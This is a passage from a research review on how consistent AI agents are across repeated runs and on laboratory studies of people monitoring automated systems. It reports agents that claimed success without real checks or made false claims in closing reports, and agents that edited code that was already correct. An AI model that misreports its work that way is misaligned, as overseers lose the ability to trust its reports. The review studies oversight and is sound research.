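If consistent behaviour is a weak but real sign of correctness, an operator may be able to use it. Mehta simulated two ways of using three runs per question. The first takes the majority answer. The second accepts an answer only if all three runs agree and leaves the other questions unanswered, presumably for a person to handle.

| Model | One run | Majority of three | Only when three agree | Questions answered when three must agree |
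|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Voting barely improved accuracy. It can change an answer only when the runs disagree, and it corrects a mistake only when the right answer is the most common one. Wang and colleagues found in 2023 that voting raised accuracy by 5 to 17 points on reasoning problems that a model answers in one go. Mehta attributes the difference to agents committing early. If an agent searches for the wrong person at the second step, everything it reads afterwards is about the wrong person, and other runs that start with the same search make the same mistake.

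Selective answering works better for Claude, GPT-5 and Llama because it only has to set aside the questions on which the runs disagree, not find the right answer. Those questions include many of the errors. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue that a system behaves reliably when it detects that its reasoning is unsupported and passes the case to a person. Pass^k would count this handover as a failure.

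For every 100 questions, a single run of Claude gives about 18 or 19 wrong answers. Requiring three matching answers leaves 62 questions answered, seven or eight of them wrongly, and 38 for a person. A single run would have been right on about 27 of those 38, so the person would spend most of their time on questions the agent could have answered. The seven or eight unanimous errors would go out with the highest reliability rating the method can give. Requiring five matching answers instead of three raised GPT-5's accuracy only from 88.1% to 90.2% and left more than half of the questions unanswered.

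Gemini is the exception, and the reason seems to be that it often reached the same wrong answer by different routes. Three Gemini runs agreed on 64.7% of questions and were wrong on 26.6% of those, which is about 17% of all questions. That is nearly twice the 9.0% on which Gemini was wrong while following a steady path, which Mehta calls consistent-wrong questions. Comparing the answers would not have exposed the errors reached by different routes, but comparing the actions might have, and the number of action sequences was the best predictor of Gemini's failures. Mehta attributes the exception to Gemini's high rate of consistent-wrong questions, but this is not convincing because GPT-5's rate is the same.

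That predictor still misses many failures. If one failed question and one successful one are picked at random, guessing that the less consistent of the two is the failure would be right 78% of the time for Gemini, 71% for Llama, 69% for GPT-5 and 62% for Claude, the most consistent agent. These figures use the best measure for each model, and chance would be 50%. On a smaller set of 100 questions, consistency identified the failure 65–74% of the time for Claude, GPT-5 and Llama, compared with 48–55% for the agents' own confidence ratings.

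### Which differences between runs matter

HotpotQA agents only look things up, but the April 2026 study *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* gave agents tools that take actions, with simulated email, calendars, contacts and inventories. Six models, the newest from 2025, each performed 19 tasks ten times, for a total of 1,140 runs. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between runs averaged 0.87 for the choice and order of tools and 0.69 for the arguments, which are the details the agent filled in, such as a date or a search phrase.

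Only the choice and order of tools predicted success. Their similarity across runs had a correlation of 0.32 with correctness and accounts for the difference between 90.2% and 61.2% mentioned earlier. The similarity of arguments had a correlation of 0.12, too small to distinguish from zero. The paper concludes that varied arguments are harmless, since a search for "Alice" finds the same contact as a search for "alice".

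Part of that result was built into the grading. A run counted as correct only if the agent had called every tool the task required, so an agent that skipped a tool on some runs lost points for both consistency and correctness. The study graded arguments much more loosely. For a task that involved emailing Alice about a meeting, it checked that the message went to her address and mentioned 3pm. The study shows that agents seldom varied their arguments in ways that failed such checks, but it cannot show that arguments are safe to ignore. In the thousand-request example, the agent that destroyed a customer's records called the right tool in the right order but gave it the wrong pair of accounts.

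The two studies also disagree about whether early differences between runs are a useful warning. In the tool-calling study, 60% of the differences between runs began in the first two steps, and the paper recommends comparing those steps with a reference run and flagging any departure. Mehta tested a similar idea and found that agreement at the second step was almost useless for predicting whether the final answer would be right. The betting test gave 49% for Llama, 50% for GPT-5, 58% for Gemini and 60% for Claude. Runs may well diverge early, but they often still reach the same result, so an overseer who investigated every early departure would get many false alarms.

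### Models of late 2026

Newer models have since outperformed all of those above. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models in November, 16 of them released after the team finished writing the questions in July. The exam has 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants, and each model tried each prompt six times.

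The five best models were right on 96% to 98% of single tries. On average, they had an 85.8% chance of getting all four prompts in a family right on four tries each. Much of that drop is arithmetic, because a model must succeed 16 times in a row and each try carries a small chance of error. The results for single prompts are more informative. The table gives the chance that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the best performer, would fail one try and the chance that it would fail four in a row.

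| Reasoning effort | Fails one try | Fails four tries in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 5.1% | 2.1% |
| Highest | 2.2% | 2.1% |

More reasoning almost eliminated the model's intermittent failures but left its persistent ones unchanged. At the highest reasoning setting, if the model failed a prompt once, it would nearly always fail it again. Weaker models still had more of a mix of intermittent and persistent failures. Claude Opus 5.5 failed 8.8% of single tries and failed all four tries in 5.8% of sequences of four. Averaged over all 18 models, roughly half of the shortfall on the 16-success score came from prompts that a model got wrong on all six tries.

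Kelly and colleagues do not report whether models that failed a prompt repeatedly gave the same wrong answer each time, so re-running a prompt and comparing the answers might still expose some of these failures. Many of the errors would be easy to overlook, because in 40% of the cases where a model failed a prompt, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. Checking the answer with a different model would not always help. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one of the four variants but found the other three much easier.

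These error rates do not represent everyday use, because the team kept only prompts that had made at least one of an earlier group of models fail, and the models answered in one turn without tools. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers were mistakes in reading images. People also made mistakes; an individual got 90.8% of the original prompts right.

Agents on long tasks remain much less consistent. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (October 2026) examined five runs per task on Terminal-Bench, where agents work in a computer's command line and automatic tests check the final state of the machine. Five agents had recorded a total of 180 passes. On 68 of those, the result changed between pass and fail across the five runs. This happened on 21 of 43 passes for Claude Fable 5.1, 13 of 47 for Claude Opus 5.5, and 11 of 37 for GPT-6.1 Sol.

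The other 112 passes were stable, but 36 of them failed further checks. Re-running the benchmark's own grader failed to confirm 22, and another 14 failed checks for answers with no traceable computation or for false claims in the agent's closing report. A stable pass is therefore better evidence than a single pass, but any weakness in the grader still affects it.

Consistency scores can change when a test is repeated. On a different benchmark, Sediqin and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of 87 tasks, and the result varied on 25.3% of them. When they repeated the test on 50 of those tasks under the same configuration, the result varied on 46.0%. A difference of a few points between two agents' consistency scores therefore means very little, because one agent's score can change by about 20 points between tests.

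The late-2026 results are more encouraging about progress than those of Rabanser and colleagues. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tested agents that diagnose the causes of system failures, running each case three times. Replacing a weaker model, Luna, with a stronger one, Sol, raised the share of cases solved at least once by only 2 to 7 points, but the share solved on some runs and not others fell from 32–36% to 7–8%. Almost all the improvement came from reliably solving cases that the weaker model had solved only some of the time. This helps anyone who uses the agent, but it gives overseers fewer warnings of errors, because disagreement between runs was the easiest warning to obtain and a more consistent agent produces it less often.

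### No overseer in the experiment

Volunteers or staff solved the exam prompts, an annotator sorted the misgraded answers in Mehta's study, and others labelled agents' closing messages for Sediqin and colleagues. None of them had to supervise an agent through a long run of good work and decide how closely to read the next result. The studies can therefore measure how often a consistent agent is wrong, but not how often a supervisor would catch the errors or whether consistency makes people less vigilant.

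Overseers also rarely have the signal that repeated-run tests examine, because in ordinary use each request runs only once. To compare runs, they would have to pay for every request several times. For an action such as merging two accounts, they would also have to run the extra attempts on a copy of the database, since the first attempt on the real one may already have deleted the records.

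## Repeated-run evidence of agents that make the same mistake every time

An agent that fails a task on all five attempts may have made five different mistakes or the same mistake five times. An overseer who compared the attempts would notice different mistakes, but a repeated mistake would look like agreement. The most detailed evidence comes from agents that repair software, because researchers can run a project's own tests on each patch and read the patches side by side.

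### Five patches and no repair

Mehta's *Confident and Wrong*, released in March 2026, tested four models on 50 bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems reported to open-source Python projects. All four models used the same simple software to type commands into a computer. Each run started with a fresh copy of the code and was limited to 250 steps.

A task is silently failed when all five of an agent's runs submit a patch and none of the patches works. The silent semantic failure rate is the share of the agent's failed runs that come from these tasks. GPT-5 failed 139 of its 250 runs, and 95 of those failures were on its 19 silently failed tasks, so its rate was 68%.

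| Model | Runs that submitted a patch | Runs that fixed the bug | Silently failed tasks, of 50 | Silent semantic failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 65% | 7 | 40% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 | 68% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 | 16% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 | 80% |

The rate describes the kind of failures an agent has, not how many. An agent that fixed 49 of 50 bugs on every run but submitted five bad patches for the last one would score 100%. The share of all tasks that failed silently is more useful to an overseer. It ranged from 8% to 66%, compared with the 7% assumed in the shared-misreading model.

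Gemini's rate is low in large part because some of its runs never finished. On one bug, which kept a program from saving a chart with a movable legend, Gemini spent all 250 steps of every run rereading the same files and submitted nothing. Nobody would have mistaken that for a repair. Claude and GPT-5 fixed the bug every time. An operator who ranked the models by how often they submitted a patch would put Gemini last, although it fixed more bugs than GPT-5.

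GPT-5 failed all five runs on 19 bugs. If it had had the same 44% chance of success on every run of every bug, it would have done so on about three. All four models fixed most bugs either every time or never. Mehta attributes this to agents settling on a reading of the problem early and arriving at the same reading on each run. The pattern of results alone does not establish that explanation, because some bugs may be too hard for a model, which could fail them in a different way each time.

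### One misreading or several

One of Mehta's cases shows the proposed mechanism. Astropy, a library for astronomers, silently converted one kind of data to another type when a user added it to a table. The correct fix was a four-line change that removed the conversion. Claude interpreted the task as adding a warning about the conversion while leaving it in place. It took 30 to 50 steps to do this in each of five runs, and all five patches failed. GPT-5 misread the task the same way, took about seven steps, and also failed all five times.

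To check whether this was typical, Mehta measured how alike the failed patches were. On a scale from 0 to 1, the text of GPT-5's patches for the same silently failed bug overlapped by 0.27 on average, compared with 0.01 for patches to unrelated bugs. A measure of similarity in content gave 0.85 and 0.53, respectively. Mehta calls the wrong patches "nearly identical", which is too strong for a text overlap of 0.27.

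The comparison with unrelated bugs is also too easy a test, because two patches for the same bug usually edit the same part of the code and so look alike whether they work or not. Mehta separately reports each model's patch similarity across runs on all the bugs, which is 0.29 for GPT-5. If both results use the same measure, as they appear to, GPT-5's patches were about as similar on the bugs it silently failed as on bugs in general. The same is roughly true of the other three models. The similarity scores are compatible with a repeated misreading but do not prove one. They also suggest that an overseer could not have spotted the silent failures by checking how well the patches agreed.

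A steady step count would not have helped either. Claude's step count varied the least from run to run, but its patches were the least similar of the four models'. Llama's step count varied more than three times as much as Claude's, and its patches were more than twice as similar.

Eight of the 50 bugs were not fixed by any model on any run, and seven were silent failures for at least three of the four models. Mehta calls these interpretation traps, meaning that the obvious reading of the bug report points to the wrong fix. About 17 of GPT-5's 19 silent failures were also silent failures for Llama, but Llama had so many that 12 or 13 would have overlapped by chance.

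Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, studied 19 agents on all 500 tasks of the same benchmark, with one run each. There were 55 tasks that no agent solved. Twelve of those needed only a small change to a single file, and human annotators had judged that each would take less than an hour. The researchers read the best agents' patches for these 12 and found that the agents had located the right file every time. In ten cases, though, the agent had treated a symptom or misjudged the scope of the repair.

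In one of the ten, a plotting library doubled a figure's resolution on certain screens and then saved the doubled value, so the resolution doubled again whenever someone reopened the figure. A three-line change that saves the original value fixes the problem. The best agent instead edited four other files to prevent the doubling on screen. The agents' patches passed the agents' own tests, so an overseer who relied on those tests would have approved the patches.

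Changing the software around a model barely changes which tasks it fails. Two agents in the study used Claude Opus 4.5 with different software, and each solved about 79% of the tasks. They had the same result on 93% of tasks, compared with about 66% if their failures had been independent, so each agent failed more than four-fifths of the tasks the other failed.

### Prompts that did not help

If agents fail because they misread the task, asking them to think about it first might help. Mehta tried two such prompts. With the first, agents had to state their understanding of the bug and their plan before editing anything. GPT-5's success rate went from 44.4% to 46.0%, which is four more working patches in 250 runs, and Claude's went from 65.2% to 64.8%. With the second, GPT-5 had to write a small failing test before making the repair, and its success rate was 44.0%.

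Both results make sense if the misreading comes first, because an agent that has misunderstood a bug will describe its misunderstanding when asked and will write a test for the wrong behaviour. The second prompt reduced GPT-5's silent failures from 19 tasks to 16, but that may not reflect any improvement. About six runs now ended without a patch, and a single missing patch removes a task from the count.

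Mehta also tested whether agents notice when there is nothing to repair. In ten of the tasks, the code already contained the correct patch, but the agent still received the original bug report. Across 50 runs per model, every model edited the correct code on 60% to 90% of runs, with GPT-5 lowest at 60%. Mehta attributes this to a bias towards action, which would also explain why agents submit patches that don't work. The instructions probably contributed, since a request to fix a bug implies that the bug exists. The count also doesn't distinguish harmless edits from ones that break something. Still, an overseer could not take a tidy patch from one of these agents as evidence that the code had needed fixing.

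### Tests that reject good patches

Faulty tests can also make an agent fail five times out of five. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had helped create SWE-bench Verified, published an audit of the 27.6% of the benchmark's tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that reject working fixes. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks model performance, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

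This objection is strongest for the tasks that no agent ever solved, including Mehta's eight and perhaps some of the 12 small repairs, and weaker for the rest. GPT-5 submitted a patch on every run, so its 19 silent failures must include all eight of the bugs that no model fixed. Each of the remaining 11 was fixed by at least one other model, so the tests for those bugs accept some repair, although they might reject other good ones.

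The study also used only 50 bugs, so the 95% confidence interval for GPT-5's success rate runs from 36% to 52%. All the bugs were in Python, where no compiler rejects faulty code before it runs. Newer models have since overtaken all four that Mehta tested.

### How much of the error is random

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) found in *The Hot Mess of AI* that AI failures become less consistent as tasks get longer. They split models' errors into bias and variance and measured variance's share of the total. A share of 0 means that an agent's errors are the same on every run, and a share near 1 means that they are almost entirely random. They collected at least 30 answers per question from 2025 models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, on science, general knowledge and AI safety. They also ran all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks 30 times.

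The variance share rose as models reasoned longer and took more actions. Difficulty explains some of this, because models think longer about hard questions. But when the team split each task's runs into a shorter and a longer half, the longer runs had a much higher variance share and nearly the same success rate. The effect of model size was mixed. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were at least as random as those of smaller models. Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI systems working on complex tasks are more likely to fail in ways that resemble industrial accidents than by steadily pursuing a wrong goal.

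For coding tasks, the calculation goes test by test. If an agent passes a test on a share p of its runs, its average error on that test is

1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p)

where the first term on the right is bias and the second is variance. Dividing the variance by the total gives p, so the variance share for a single test is just the pass rate. An agent that used to fail a hard test every time and now passes it on 30% of runs has raised its variance share from 0 to 30% by getting better. Growing randomness on hard tasks can therefore be a sign of progress.

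The same formula applies to Mehta's results if each bug is treated as a single test. GPT-5's 19 silent failures account for 95 of its 139 failed runs and contribute no variance. The other 44 failed runs were on the 31 bugs it fixed at least once. However those 44 were spread across the bugs, variance made up at most 22% of the total error, so by this measure GPT-5's errors were mostly bias.

That result is compatible with *The Hot Mess of AI*, since a variance share can rise with task length and still be small on short tasks. GPT-5 averaged 10.5 steps per run and had a silent semantic failure rate of 68%, while Gemini averaged 78.5 steps and had a rate of 16%. Across all of Mehta's results, silent failure was somewhat more common where runs were shorter, with a correlation of −0.26. Hägele and colleagues would predict this direction, but the correlation could also reflect other differences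 between the four models.

How runs are scored also affects whether an agent's errors look consistent. Suppose a repair must pass two tests, and an agent fails the first on half its runs and the second on the other half. It never fixes the bug, so Mehta would count a silent failure, but if each test is scored separately, half of the agent's error is variance. Another agent could write 30 very different bad patches that all fail the same test, and *The Hot Mess of AI* would count its error entirely as bias. Neither method shows whether an agent repeated the same mistake or made different mistakes that led to the same test result.

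Recent results on much longer tasks have the same ambiguity. In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) gave nine models 69 projects in November. Each project was a chain of 5 to 15 requests that built on the agent's earlier code, with hours allowed for each request. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 18.5% of its attempts. It made four attempts at each project and never completed 47 of the 69, which account for 84% of its failed attempts. By the pass-or-fail calculation, at most 9% of its error was variance, even on tasks this long. But an attempt fails if any one of its steps fails, so four failed attempts at a project may have failed at different steps. Zeng and colleagues also found that failing agents often stopped early and reported success after checking their work only against their own expectations.

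To settle the matter, someone would have to run a current agent dozens of times on the same long tasks, check the tests for faults, and have people sort the failed patches by the mistake behind them. Five runs are not enough, because an agent with a 20% chance of fixing a bug in each run will fail all five about a third of the time. It will fail 30 runs in a row only about once in 800.

Very low variance can also mean that an agent is not working at all. *SWE-NFI* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could tidy up existing code without changing what it does, using the same 188 tasks in each of five rounds. One agent, which combined GPT-4.1 with mini-SWE-agent, produced valid code on 98.4% of tasks in every round. But in every round, only 4.8% of that code passed the checks for unchanged behaviour, and the agent's improvement score was 0.0. When the same model ran with different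 agent software, it passed the checks 66.3% of the time, so the steady result came from the combination of model and software. A dashboard that tracked only variation would have ranked this agent as the best of the eight.

### Mistakes that different models share

An overseer who suspects that an agent is repeating a mistake could ask a different model, but this is of limited help because different models' errors are also correlated. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined rough numerical estimates, such as how many piano tuners work in a city. The errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of about 0.9, and those of two answers from different models about 0.6. The formula for correlated votes implies that any number of runs of one model provides at most as much information as 1.1 independent runs, and any number of different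 models at most as much as 1.7. Removing the questions with suspect answer keys changed the shared error by only about 5%, so faulty keys were not the main cause.

The same pattern appears on multiple-choice questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but majority voting provides no way to identify which one.

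Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, worked out how much it helps to choose a checker from a different family of models. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same false claim 4% of the time. With a correlation of 0.36, that share is 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces it to 8.2%, while keeping the correlation at 0.36 and cutting each model's error rate to 15% reduces it to 6.8%. The experiments, on 15 models with openly available weights, fit this arithmetic. Pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted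 fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. That share rose slightly when the models' verdicts were read another way. An overseer choosing a model for a second opinion should therefore give more weight to its accuracy than to who built it.

Asking models about the opposite of a claim can expose some of the errors that comparing two models' answers misses. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and this can be detected without an answer key. Depending on the test, this method revealed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers. It missed the rest because both models had accepted the false claim and rejected the true one, so their answers were consistent.

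Voting can still be worthwhile when most of the voters are good. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers independently wrote the same missile-launch program, and their programs failed together far more often than expected by chance. In the new experiment, coding agents using models from several companies wrote the program in three programming languages. Forty-eight versions passed an entry test of 200 cases and then ran on a million random inputs. Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures had been independent.

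Most of these joint failures came from one mistake in geometry. The program has to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which requires finding the smallest circle that contains them. Many agents instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be far larger when the points lie nearly in a line. Changing the programming language or the company behind the model did not reliably prevent this. In 158 pairs, the two programs came from different agent systems and each failed at least once. In 87 of those pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

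Ron and colleagues then formed every possible group of three programs and took each group's majority answer. Average failures per million inputs fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Much of that gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times; without it, the single-program average would have been about 173. More than two-thirds of the groups never failed, because 27 of the 48 programs had no observed errors and could usually outvote a faulty one. But when two programs in a group shared the circle mistake, the majority answer was wrong.

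## Laboratory experiments on people monitoring automated systems

A repeated mistake does the most damage when the person checking the work has stopped looking closely. Long before there were AI agents, psychologists studied whether consistent machines make people check less closely, mostly using simulated cockpits, process plants and cars. Unlike repeated-run tests, their experiments include a person who has to notice when the machine fails.

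### Why a predictable machine earns trust

In 1987 the psychologist Bonnie Muir took a theory of how couples come to trust each other and applied it to people's trust in machines. In that theory, trust starts with predictability, because at first people can observe only whether the other party behaves consistently from day to day. Dependability comes later, once the other party has proved reliable in situations that carried some risk. The last stage is faith, which extends trust to situations nobody has seen yet. Each stage goes further beyond the evidence, so an overseer who has watched an agent merge 500 accounts the same way has good grounds for predicting the steps of the next merge, weaker grounds for thinking it will pick the right pair, and hardly any for thinking it will cope with a new kind of duplicate.

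Muir and Neville Moray tested the theory in 1996 with people running a simulated milk pasteurisation plant, and the stages did not appear in the expected order. Faith tracked overall trust most closely at the start, and predictability did so only later. The operators' trust depended mainly on how competent they thought the automation was. Predictability still mattered, since a small erratic fault in a pump lowered trust more than a larger constant one. This is sensible because an operator can correct for a pump that always delivers 10% too little. The more the operators trusted the automation, the less they watched it.

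*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes analytic, analogical and affective processes by which people come to trust a machine. An overseer who samples 50 finished requests and counts the errors is using the analytic process. Another might trust the agent by analogy, because its notes read like those of a careful clerk, or by feeling, because there were no unpleasant surprises that month. A steady manner can raise trust by analogy and by feeling even when a count of errors would not. Overseers who check less because they trust the agent also find fewer of the failures that would have lowered their trust.

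However, Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) point out in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* that people may stop monitoring a machine they distrust simply because they have too much else to do. A theory of trust therefore cannot settle whether a machine's consistency makes people less vigilant. Settling that requires an experiment that varies the consistency and counts the failures people miss.

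### A steady failure rate and a changing one

In the best-known study, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) put 40 people through two experiments on a simplified flight simulator. An earlier technical report, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), details the main experiment, which had 24 participants.

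Each participant did three jobs at once. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a window, pumped fuel between tanks to hold two of them at a set level, and watched four gauges for pointers that had moved off centre. Sixteen gauge faults occurred every ten minutes, at unpredictable moments, and a computer caught and corrected most of them. When it caught one, a red light came on and the gauge returned to normal within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press the right key before the software reset the gauge.

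The computer's failure rate was the same in every ten-minute block for some participants and alternated between low and high for others.

| Group | Faults the computer missed, per block of 16 | Total missed in the first ten blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, high reliability (87.5%) | 2 | 20 |
| Constant, low reliability (56.25%) | 7 | 70 |
| Alternating | 2 and 7 in turn | 45 |

People who worked with constant automation caught 33% of the computer's failures, compared with 82% for people who worked with alternating automation. The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but they did in every later block. For the last 20 minutes, the experimenters switched off the computer's fault detection, so participants had to catch all 16 faults per block themselves. The constant-automation group improved but still did not catch up with the other group.

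In the other experiment, participants had only the gauges to watch. They caught nearly all the failures, and it made no difference whether the failure rate was constant or changing. In this set-up, a constant failure rate affected how well people monitored only when they had other work.

Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted the main result from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment", which holds that people form a fixed attitude to a device when they first encounter it, and that each later encounter of the same kind strengthens the attitude. On this view, people don't settle into a fixed attitude if the automation keeps changing.

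### What the design isolates

The design deals fairly well with the rival explanation that people notice failures more when there are more of them. Averaged over its two subgroups, the constant condition had 45 failures in the first ten blocks, the same as the alternating condition. Within the constant condition, people who saw seven failures per block did no better than people who saw two. This second comparison is weak, however, because an even split of 24 people would leave only six in each constant subgroup, and a test that small could easily miss a sizeable difference. In a later experiment, May, Molloy and Parasuraman found that people did catch more failures when the automation was less reliable, although still fewer than when they did the job by hand. Frequency therefore probably matters, but it cannot explain a gap between two conditions with the same average.

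Surprise is harder to rule out. The alternating automation became noticeably better or worse every ten minutes, so the gap between the groups could mean that a steady failure rate makes people less vigilant, or that a change in the rate makes them more alert. Both groups had detected faults at similarly high rates when they worked the gauges by hand, which suggests that constant automation did lower their vigilance. But this manual practice lasted only ten minutes and required a response to every fault, which inflates the baseline.

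To make the automation steady, Parasuraman and colleagues held the number of failures per block constant but left their timing unpredictable. A computer that misses seven of 16 faults at random is not consistent in the everyday sense. The experiment is closer to a comparison between an agent with a stable error rate and one whose error rate varies from week to week, for example because its developer keeps changing the model.

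People in the constant groups may not have known how bad the automation was. They got a visible response when they caught a fault, but when they missed one the pointer went back to the centre. Suppose someone in the low-reliability group caught a third of the seven failures in a block. That person would have seen the computer handle nine faults and miss about two, and might have put its reliability at 80%, when it was 56%. An overseer who judges an agent by the errors that are discovered has the same problem.

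The instructions may also have been part of the reason participants neglected the gauges. The experimenters told them to focus on the joystick and fuel tasks because the gauges were automated, though they warned that the automation was imperfect and needed supervision. But the alternating groups had the same instructions and caught far more failures without doing measurably worse on the other two tasks. With so few participants, a small decline in performance on those tasks could have gone unnoticed.

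The safety of the whole system depends on both the operator's attention and the computer's reliability. If the average detection rates apply to each group, the computer that steadily caught 87.5% of faults and its inattentive operator together dealt with about 92%. The alternating computer caught only 72% on its own, but with a more attentive operator the total came to about 95%. This advantage would be smaller with a more reliable computer. If the computer missed only one fault in 100, the attentive operator would leave 1.8 faults per 1,000 uncorrected and the inattentive one 6.7, a difference that would matter only if an uncorrected fault could have very serious consequences.

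### Replications and exceptions

In the original simulator the gauges were at the edge of the screen, so participants might have missed failures because they were looking elsewhere. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997) moved the gauges to the centre. The six people who worked with constant automation again monitored worse than the six who worked with alternating automation. In their review of this research, Merritt and colleagues infer that the cause is where people direct their attention, not simply where they look.

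Eye movements matter too, however. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) repeated the flight-simulator experiment with an eye tracker and linked poor detection to looking at the gauges less. In a companion experiment, they found that people monitored better after an explanation of when the automation was likely to fail. This is useful evidence about what steadiness does. If people relax because they lack a reason to expect failure at any particular moment, a reason can partly replace the jolt that changing automation provides. (Returning the automated task to the person from time to time is another proposed remedy.)

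Real equipment fails much less often than two times in 16, so *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), by Molloy and Parasuraman, had the automation fail just once in a 30-minute session. Among people doing all three flight tasks, more caught the failure when it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. People who only watched the gauges did equally well early and late. A third group, who did a simple visual task, also got worse with time. The decline among people doing all three tasks appears to support the idea that people relax as a spotless record gets longer, but the third group's results suggest that some of it may just come from watching a dull display for half an hour.

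Bailey (2004), in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity*, reported two further studies with a simulated aviation display, one of which tested for a single failure across three sessions. Participants monitored badly when the system was as reliable as real equipment, and they got worse as they gained experience with it. Participants who trusted the system more, or whose displays were more mentally demanding, also monitored it less well, and the effect of mental demand was among the largest. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, also present the work. The studies provide good evidence that reliability and experience reduce vigilance, but little evidence about consistency, because a more reliable system has a better record, fails more rarely and behaves more steadily all at once.

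Thackray and Touchstone (1989), the oldest experiment in this group, found no complacency. People monitored simulated air traffic for two hours, some with a computer aid that warned of possible collisions. The aid failed twice, once early and once late. People who had the aid were somewhat slower to respond to the early failure, but not to the late one, when complacency should have been at its worst. They may have avoided complacency because they had nothing else to do, like the participants in Parasuraman and colleagues' single-task experiment. Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 review of how people use automation lists workload, along with reliability and consistency, among the things that affect monitoring.

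In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 people monitored three automated displays at once, which were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. They did worse when the workload was high, but they caught failures at about the same rate on all three displays and divided their gaze almost equally among them. They seem to have formed a single level of trust in the whole system. If overseers of several agents do the same, they will check a good agent and a bad one equally closely. Participants were also about 2.5 times as likely to overlook a problem that the automation had failed to report as to overlook a false alarm. An agent's silent errors are similar to those unreported problems.

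### When there is almost nothing to find

People easily miss rare failures even when they aren't relying on automation. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search cluttered pictures for tools, a simplified version of screening luggage for weapons. When half the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. They missed 16% when one picture in ten had a tool, and 30% when only one in 100 did. Psychologists call this increase in misses the prevalence effect.

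It would be natural to blame boredom, and people did give up sooner when tools were rare. But signal detection theory, which treats each picture as providing uncertain evidence, suggests another cause. The searcher has to decide how much evidence is enough to report a tool. If p is the share of pictures with a tool, a searcher who wants as few errors as possible should report one only when the picture is more than

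(1 − p) / p

times as likely to look that way with a tool in it as without. At 50% prevalence this threshold is 1, and at 1% it is 99. The last column of the table shows how often such a searcher would miss a tool. It assumes bell-shaped distributions of evidence and an eye just good enough to produce the observed 7% at even odds.

| Share of pictures with a tool | Tools people missed | Tools an error-minimising searcher would miss |
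|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% | 22% |
| 1% | 30% | 51% |

At 1% prevalence, this searcher misses half the tools but makes only about six mistakes in 1,000 pictures. Someone who kept the original threshold would make about 67, nearly all of them false alarms. The real searchers therefore missed fewer rare targets than they would have if they had only been minimizing the number of errors. Their performance is alarming because overlooking a gun is far worse than opening a suitcase unnecessarily. If it were 99 times worse, the right threshold would go back to 1.

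Some of the misses in such experiments happen because people press the wrong button by reflex. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let searchers correct their previous answer, and the prevalence effect largely disappeared, because people often realised their mistake just after pressing "no". Wolfe and colleagues then found that with harder pictures the effect persisted even when people could correct their answers. An undo button would help an overseer who approves a command by reflex and notices the mistake a second later, but not one who never saw the problem.

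### Drivers who watched and did not act

Looking more often does not always keep people from missing an automated system's failures. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), 106 Volvo employees drove a self-steering car around a test track. The car followed another vehicle smoothly for 30 minutes at up to 70 km/h. Then the vehicle in front swerved, revealing an inflatable car or a filled rubbish bag in the lane about three seconds ahead.

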